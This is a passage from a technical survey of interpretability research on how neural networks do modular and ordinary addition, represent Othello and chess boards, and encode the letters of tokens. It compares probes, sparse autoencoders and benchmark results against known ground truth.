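Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They take the raw score of the correct answer for every pair and compute

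distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

where spread means standard deviation. If the score depends mainly on a − b, the result is close to 0. The network with fixed attention came out at 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention at 0.85.

Another measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. An algorithm that first averages the two vectors should respond the same way to a change in either, and one that multiplies them generally should not. The cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

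Zhong and colleagues also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its output with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, researchers might have taken 75% as decent support for the Clock.

These measures depend on the pattern of the outputs and gradients, so "Pizza" is a label for a family of circuits. In one-layer networks, Zhong and colleagues found that making attention more dependent on the input favoured the Clock, while increasing the width favoured the Pizza. The two algorithms don't account for every network. Only 34% of the networks with perfect accuracy met the strict test for circular number vectors, and in networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the remaining networks arranged the numbers along a line or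 a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left their algorithms for later study.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are distinct depends on how much detail one wants. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions networks learn. Both the Clock and the Pizza put numbers on circles, arrive at the angle of a + b, and add up cosines over several frequencies. But they combine a and b by different operations, and they fail in different cases. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. A network may also mix the two, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

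Periodic features also appear outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that learned modular addition from images. The model combined the features using the same trigonometric identities. The analysis follows the one by Nanda and colleagues, so a comparison with the Pizza formula would make the result more informative.

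### Three accounts of ordinary addition

Language models learn to add from general text, and their sums do not wrap round. Researchers have described what they do in three ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these right. Each number is a single token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate its activation using nine quantities:

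a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and the other eight give positions on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole representation a generalized helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 tracks whether the number is even.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the correct number, and measured how much the raw score of the correct sum rose. At the best layer, inserting the real activation raised the score by 8.34, and inserting the helix raised it by 7.21. Using the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. As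 a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in random order and found that it had no causal relevance.

The helix did worse on some other tasks. When the task was to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, the helix and the polynomial both scored 4.55, while the nine directions scored 5.24. The models probably represent something about numbers that the helix misses.

GPT-J's activation at the final token, where the model has to answer, resembles a helix for a + b. Attention heads bring in the helices for a and b, MLPs 14 to 18 build the a + b helix, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm.

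That goes further than their evidence, because they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They only hypothesize that this step uses the trigonometric identities. A Pizza network also ends up with the angle of a + b, so finding that angle does not show which algorithm produced it. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, and that the a + b helix had less causal effect in Llama than in the other models.

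In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama-3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure, and about 200 neurons in each of its middle and late MLPs were enough to produce correct answers.

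Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the score of the right answer, and these increases add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, although the threshold was fairly low. A neuron qualified if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covered.

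They then switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems covered by the rule, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons chosen for each problem had a larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given problem. It stayed far higher when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons.

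On average, more neurons applied to the problems Llama-3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. The model's errors therefore don't seem to come from too few rules applying.

The third account is about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model. Anthropic used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, then traces how the substitute's units affect one another on a given prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly.

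On this prompt, the approximate path gave a sum near 92. The exact path used a unit that works like an entry in an addition table. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. Together the two paths give 95. The same unit was active in a list of academic citations, where the year of a journal's 36th volume was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the unit supplies the last digit.

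When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. A model's description of how it did a sum therefore cannot be used to check whether an interpretability method's findings are correct.

### Do the accounts conflict?

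The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 10 in a + b. A neuron that responds to results within a certain range could combine a long-period wave with the linear part of the helix. Claude's path for the last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10, and its path for the approximate sum corresponds to the line and the circle with period 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter and regard them as part of a larger mechanism.

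Researchers still disagree about whether the models apply one formula to all pairs or many separate rules. The knockout experiments do not settle this, because switching off the neurons for sums ending in 5 should hurt those sums in either case. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values computed from the helix and kept about 75% of the performance. This result supports the periodic description well, but GPT-J may also use rules that the helix does not capture.

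Claude's addition table may be weaker evidence for separate rules than it looks, because the substitute model is built to break a computation into distinct units. It might also break a smooth rotation into pieces such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms it sees may be artefacts of its tools, and that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The modulo-113 network, which is known to add by rotation, would make a good control. If the same method found an addition table there too, the table in Claude would be weak evidence against rotation.

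The method may also differ between models. GPT-J and Llama 3 represent a number such as 36 as one token, while Gemma 2 splits it into digits and needs some way to combine them. None of the three accounts establishes how larger and newer models add.

### The carry digit as a target

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is a general test of interpretability methods with four main tasks, including two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and has two tracks with different goals.

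In the circuit localization track, methods have to find the connections that matter for a task, and the benchmark scores a proposed circuit C by its faithfulness to the full network N:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full network. The benchmark computes this value for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance from 1, so lower scores are better. On arithmetic in Llama, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.00 to two decimal places, and randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75. This is an excellent result, but it concerns where the computation happens and does not show whether the circuit works by rotation or by rules.

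Mueller and colleagues also included one network with a planted circuit, built the way InterpBench builds its networks, so they could score whether methods found the right connections. The rankings by this score did not match the rankings by faithfulness well. On GPT-2's version of the same task, plain attribution patching was far more faithful when it swapped in activations from another input than when it used averages (0.03 against 0.29, where lower is better). On the planted circuit, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). This is only one planted network, but the mismatch is a reason not to use faithfulness as a measure of whether a method finds the right connections.

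The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find a particular intermediate quantity. For addition, Mueller and colleagues chose the carry digit, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. They check for it with an interchange intervention. The base prompt is 17 + 25, with a carry of 1, and the source prompt is 30 + 47, with a carry of 0. If a method has found the carry, moving only that part of the activation from the source to the base should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

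Methods differ in how they divide up the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions from labelled examples and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h̃ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps the part along the learned directions. The alternatives in the table below, apart from swapping the whole activation, divide it up without labels. They then use labels to choose which pieces to swap. "Neurons" here means single entries of the activation vector. Scores are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

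| What the method swaps | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B | Position of the correct choice, Gemma-2-2B | Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (93) | 75 (85) |
| Neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 63 (84) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 52 (81) | 63 (70) |
| SAE latents | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 51 (65) | 64 (72) |
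| The whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 44 (77) | 48 (62) |

DAS usually comes first, as expected, since it trains on the score the benchmark reports. The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is fairer, because both get the same help from labels when choosing what to swap. The latents were about level with neurons on the continent task and clearly worse on the multiple-choice one, even though training a sparse autoencoder should provide better pieces than the raw entries of the vector. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose.

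The carry results are less informative about any of the methods. Every method is at chance on Gemma, and on Llama even DAS reaches only 65% at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. People carry when they add 17 and 25 on paper, but a model may get 42 another way.

None of the three accounts of addition includes a carry. On a circle with period 100, turning from 17 by the angle for 25 gives 42 without a carry. A method that finds no carry in a model that adds this way would be correct. For Llama, a better target might be the last digit of the sum or its position on the period-100 circle, since there is separate evidence that the model represents both.

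Later entries have improved on the original scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped to locate circuits, and that non-linear ways of dividing up activations brought substantial gains in locating variables. But a non-linear method that is flexible enough might learn to produce the predicted answers even if the model has no such variable, so it would help to run the same method on a variable the model is known not to use.

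Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, consider benchmarks of this kind too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. Their competition starts from olympiad-level problems that a model has solved. Entrants use the model's internals to predict whether it would also solve altered versions, such as one with different side lengths for a triangle. The predictions are checked by running the model on the altered versions, so nobody has to assume that it computes a carry digit or any other intermediate step. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe predicted correctly 58% of the time, with a spread of about 8 points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

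## Othello and chess models checked against the board

In a board game, the position is a safer target than the carry digit. A model can add without a carry digit, but it is hard to name the legal moves without knowing what is on the squares. Researchers train a transformer on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board, and then look for the position in its activations. The rules determine the position after every move, so a short program can compute the correct answer for every square.

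Most of this work uses Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out whose disc is on a square can require tracing every move of the game.

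In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and it gets no information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

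Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU units got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a linear form.

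To find out whether the model uses this representation, they edited it. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square:

x′ = x − α ∂loss(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p is the probe and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in one layer after another, because later layers otherwise draw on the unedited board. Then they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the mistakes. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

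### Black and white, or mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, overturned the conclusion about non-linearity. They used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
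|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the old labels defeat a linear probe. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

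c = m × s

Suppose the model stores m in one direction and s in another. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, w₁m + w₂s + b, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. That gives four conditions:

| Owner of the disc | Player to move | Colour | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | Black | w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 |
| Opponent | White | Black | −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 |
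| Player to move | White | White | w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 |
| Opponent | Black | White | −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the first two gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0, so no weights work. This is the XOR problem again, and a probe with a hidden layer solves it easily. The 75% is also close to what a linear probe would get by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc at random. About 47% of squares are empty over a whole game, so that probe would get 47% plus half of 53%, or about 73%.

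The model has to predict moves for both players in turn, and as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent. Labeling discs this way lets the model use one rule for both players instead of the two it would need if it labeled them black and white.

The original answer key gave every disc its correct colour, and the nonlinear probe recovered those colours. But the key described the board in terms that the model doesn't use, so anyone testing linear methods against it would have rejected a method that works. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

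Editing the model's internal board is also simpler when each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". The edit adds a multiple of the probe's direction for one of these labels to the residual stream, with no gradient descent. This reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10 when flipping a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when erasing one.

In a later check, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a probe for each square at layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy. They then deleted each probe's directions from the activations and trained new probes. The new probes performed at chance (33%), so the model has no second linear copy of the board at that layer. In most tests on trained networks, the known answer is only about the input, but for Othello there is now also good evidence of which directions represent each square and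 that the model uses them.

Other networks have shown the same result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Probes have an advantage because researchers tell them what to look for. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the board without labels. They used Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model was trained on the text of 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each model, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They took activations only from just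 before White's move, which avoided the labelling problem because "mine" always meant white.

Their answer key is a list G of yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, which makes 768 properties. Othello has 64 squares and two kinds of disc, which makes 128. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. The first score looks for the best single latent for each property:

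coverage = (1/|G|) × sum over g in G of max over i, t of F1(latent i at threshold t, property g)

The second score, board reconstruction, lets latents work together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed every property that each latent signals with a precision of at least 95%. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any latent on its list was on, and compared the predicted board with the real one:

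reconstruction = average over boards of max over t of F1(predicted board, true board)

Empty squares do not count. The table gives the best scores for each game.

| What is scored | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
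| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because many latents stand for combinations, such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3". Suppose a white pawn is on e4 in 400 positions, and four latents each fire on a different 100 of them, depending on what else is on the board. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, and the property adds only that much to coverage. But one of the four is always on when the pawn is there, so together they recover the property with an F1 of 1.

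The chess figures are less certain than the Othello ones because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper lists the best autoencoders at only 0.41 on coverage and 0.67 on reconstruction. With either set of figures, the autoencoders score far below the probes.

The usual measures are sparsity and how well the game model still predicts moves from the reconstructed activations. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on these, but the larger ones did better on both board scores.

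### What a random model gets right

The first row of the table is a successful negative control. Heap and colleagues' randomised language models scored well with latents that fire on single tokens, but reconstructing a board takes information that no single token carries. But the control randomises the model, not the autoencoder, so unlike Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines, it does not test whether the dictionary had to be learned.

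Karvonen and colleagues had to leave out pieces still on their starting squares to get a clean control in chess. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so much of the board can be predicted from how far into the game's text the model is. An autoencoder on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction without those pieces and 0.52 with them.

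They also scored autoencoders on more strategic properties of the chess position, and here the control is harder to pass.

| Property, for the player to move | Probe, trained model | SAE coverage, trained model | SAE coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
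| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The score of 0.54 for "could give check" is only slightly above the random model's 0.52. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If a property holds in 35% of positions, this F1 is 0.52, so coverage of a common property means little without a baseline.

A low score on the random control model doesn't prove that a property requires tracking the board. Chess notation marks each check with a plus sign, so a model could get a perfect score for "is in check" from one recent character without tracking any pieces. The random model scores low on this property evidently because it fails to carry that character forward in a usable form.

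The always-on latent is also relevant to a discrepancy in the Othello scores. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the scoring code and report in *From States to Dynamics* that it averages Othello coverage over 192 properties, 64 of which describe empty squares and always score zero. If so, coverage could not exceed 0.667, and a score of 0.52 would become 0.78 without those 64. The original paper defines only 128 properties, which would impose no such limit.

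The random model's score suggests that Cao and colleagues are right. Each player's discs occupy a little over a quarter of the board on average, so a latent that is always on would score about 0.4 on a typical property. The reported 0.27 is surprisingly low for a dictionary of thousands of latents, but rescaling it in the same way gives 0.41. This check is rough because the dictionary may contain no always-on latent. If the correction holds, single latents track Othello squares much better than the published figure implies.

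### Did the autoencoders miss the squares?

In an earlier, much-cited search, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello model, a more discouraging result. The 180 features are the three possible states of each of the 60 playable squares. A feature counted as found if a single latent classified it with an AUROC above 0.9, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a companion post to the work of Karvonen and colleagues, gives the earlier result as 33 of 192 states and explains that they no longer required high recall.

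These numbers are consistent with a reconstruction score of 0.95. The four latents for the pawn on e4 would add nothing to a count of good single classifiers and 0.4 to coverage, but they would reconstruct that pawn's position perfectly. The earlier search also used a different Othello model, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap.

Whether the small number of single-square latents is a failure of the method depends on whether the model itself represents the board square by square. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that autoencoders reveal features that combine several squares, while linear probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification. But the probe directions in Othello do more than classify, since adding one to the residual stream changes the model's moves as the rules of the game predict.

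The standard autoencoder's penalty on total strength is also a reason to expect combined latents, even if the model stores each square separately. Suppose two squares have directions at right angles, and the discs on them are both present with strength 1. Two latents represent this with a total strength of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Merging squares whose discs often appear together therefore lowers the penalty.

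But the model's layers may really write information about several squares at once. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the output of each attention and MLP block of a smaller Othello model, rather than on the residual stream. One latent in the third attention block represented the state of six squares. Others marked single squares, empty squares or legal moves. He, Ge and colleagues report finding all the types of feature known from probing. This is a much weaker claim than finding all the features, because one example of each type is enough.

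So the autoencoders missed the directions for individual squares, even though the model uses these directions and a probe finds them almost perfectly. But the combined latents aren't necessarily wrong, because one layer can write information about several squares together and a later layer can read it separately for each square. Coverage alone can't determine which latents should count. That would take an experiment on what later layers respond to.

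### Rules inside single neurons

Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron in an Othello model, predicting its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", a pattern that makes C0 a legal move.

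To check that such neurons do what their trees imply, the researchers picked two patterns of three squares for each possible move, either of which makes the move legal. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern and compared positions where only that pattern applied with positions where only the second did. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell by 0.062 on average in positions with the first pattern and by 0.031 in positions with the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% and 0.8% of these positions, respectively.

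The paper's main result is an effect 5 to 10 times stronger than in the controls, but this depends on cut-offs such as 1% and on leaving out the central squares. The average fall in probability is only twice as large as in the controls. The neurons seem to contribute to the moves their rules describe, but the model also has other ways of finding those moves.

Singh and colleagues offer their trees as ground truth for testing other methods. This is a loose use of the term, because an interpretability method produced the trees. If another method disagreed with a tree about a neuron, the tree could be wrong.

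### One board model or many local rules?

Finding a representation of the board in a model doesn't explain how the model computes it. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), the model uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in layer 1 roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule does not check whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model have to correct it. This fits the 2024 report's finding that the representation of a square often strengthens and weakens several times across the layers.

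The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't. The local rules they found resemble the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic. In Othello, though, many of the heuristics compute the state of the board, which other neurons then use, so finding local rules is not evidence against an internal board.

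One reply to the report argues that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture can do. A programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it to every square in a loop, but a transformer can't easily reuse a rule at a different place on the board. Nanda and colleagues note that the model also can't replay the game move by move, because it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves.

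Their own results count against the idea that the model always works out the full board before choosing a move. For each position, they found the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the model's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had legal top moves in an earlier layer than it had the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they checked only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut might work. Yet editing the model's internal board still changed its late moves, with mistakes falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

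A board that a probe can read may also be unreliable. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the model could accept a next move after one and reject it after the other. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that near-perfect probes can coexist with memorised statistics. But in the original experiments by Li and colleagues, the best nonlinear probe for this model got 9.4% of squares wrong, so it was not near-perfect, and 5.17% of the model's top moves were illegal.

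### Illegal moves

Most of these tests cover one position at a time. Cao and colleagues also tested whether the activations reflect a break in the rules. They took legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one, leaving the earlier moves unchanged. The illegal move was on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped no discs, or on a square that would have been legal for the other player.

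A linear probe applied at the illegal move distinguished it from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. When the probe also classified the kind of violation, with four options, its accuracy was 78%. Moves to occupied squares were the hardest to identify, although they are the easiest for a person to spot. The model seldom generates illegal moves. Of 1,000 whole games the researchers sampled from it, 885 were legal throughout.

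They also tried a detector without labels, based on how far the activation moves from one turn to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. Using this difference to detect illegal moves gave an AUROC of 0.68. Measuring the distance between sparse autoencoder latents instead raised the AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight designs. This is a rare case in which an autoencoder improves on raw activations, but the researchers chose the best design on the same 500 games they used to report its score. All eight designs also scored far below the labelled probe.

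### Features in a grandmaster-level model

Chess engines are a harder test because they have to choose good moves, not just legal ones. Leela Chess Zero is a transformer that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. It receives the board as input, one token per square, so finding the pieces inside it proves little, and it is more interesting to find out what it computes from them.

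Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that Leela represents its own best future moves and that, in some positions, its choice depends on them. A model that looks ahead this way could also use many local rules, but a list of patterns on the current board would not fully describe it.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's attention and MLP blocks with sparse substitutes. They looked at where a unit fires most strongly, wrote a chess rule to describe the pattern, and used a program to check the unit's firings against the rule.

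| What the unit seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to rules that are coarser than the units, because a concept may be split among several units or one unit may absorb part of another. That is plausible, but an incorrect description could produce the same numbers. High precision is also easier to reach with a broad rule. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's, so a unit that fired at random would have a precision of 50%. Random firing would score much lower on a rare threat such as mate in one, so a precision of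 67% is more impressive there.

Interventions can help test whether a description is right. In one position, White could checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, and Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%. The unit for defence by the enemy rook was active on the neighbouring square g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%. This drop matches the description, even though the unit fires on fewer than a quarter of the squares that fit its rule.

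The researchers chose the units in the table by hand, so the scores don't show how much of Leela's computation can be described in chess terms. For a broader comparison, they asked three chess players to rate units from 1 to 5 on how consistently they fire. The sparse MLP units averaged 4.15, and Leela's own MLP neurons averaged 2.05. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable does not seem to hold for this model, at least for people who look only at the squares on which a neuron fires.

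## Spelling in language models checked against the letters of each token

Othello-GPT and Leela each play only one game. To run the same kind of check on a general language model, researchers need a fact about ordinary text that a program can look up but the model doesn't receive directly, such as the letters in a word.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, its position in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up the token's vector. The number for "short" does not encode the word's letters.

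Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new unit. The ordered list of merges determines how the tokenizer splits any word. For example, a space followed by "abcd" might be split into " a" and "bcd" if "b + c" comes before "c + d" in the list, but into " ab" and "cd" if it comes after.

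### How letters get into a model

Language models learn a good deal about the letters in their tokens. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small non-linear probes to predict from a token's input vector whether the token contains a given letter. Guessing would score 50%. The probes scored 84.0% on GPT-J, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 66.7% on a small GPT-style model that the researchers trained themselves. Sato and Sasano compared tokens of equal length, because longer tokens contain more letters and the vectors encode length. Without this control, the GPT-J score rises to 88.0%.

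To find out where the knowledge of spelling comes from, they retrained the small model on altered text. In one version, they replaced each token with a random string, using the same string every time that token appeared. This kept the grammar and meaning but made the letters arbitrary. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it appeared.

| Training text | Byte-pair tokens | Whole words as tokens |
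|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token replaced by its own random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The 58.2% is surprising, since random letters have no spelling to learn. It comes from the way the tokenizer merges letters. If "b + c" comes early in the list of merges, a token that ends in "b" will seldom stand directly before one that begins with "c", so the order of tokens carries some information about their letters. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with an artificial tokenizer. Their probes scored 62.4% on random text and 50.1% after the tokens were shuffled to destroy the pattern.

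English spelling also gives clues to a token's letters. When Sato and Sasano cut every word into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e", the probes scored 80.3% on pieces from inside words and 50.1% on pieces that begin a word. Only the pieces inside a word have to fit the letters before them. Meaning and grammar help a little too, since "slip", "slide" and "slope" share letters and sense, and "-ed" marks the past tense. Web text also contains explicit spelling lessons, but Sato and Sasano did not isolate their effect. Larger models may rely on different clues.

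A model's knowledge of letters is partly a by-product of statistics, and it need not be stored in the input vectors in a simple form. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that language models can spell out single tokens even though a linear classifier could not extract the characters from the tokens' input vectors. A method that searched only those vectors for a "starts with S" direction could therefore correctly find none.

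### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues studied the residual stream, further along in the model. Their prompts end in a line such as "dog has the first letter:", and they applied the probes and autoencoders to the activation at "dog", not at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Gemma-2-2B does well at identifying first letters for tokens of every length, but it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer.

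The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues used those with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. A second selection method gave nearly identical results, so the choice of latent probably does not explain the later findings.

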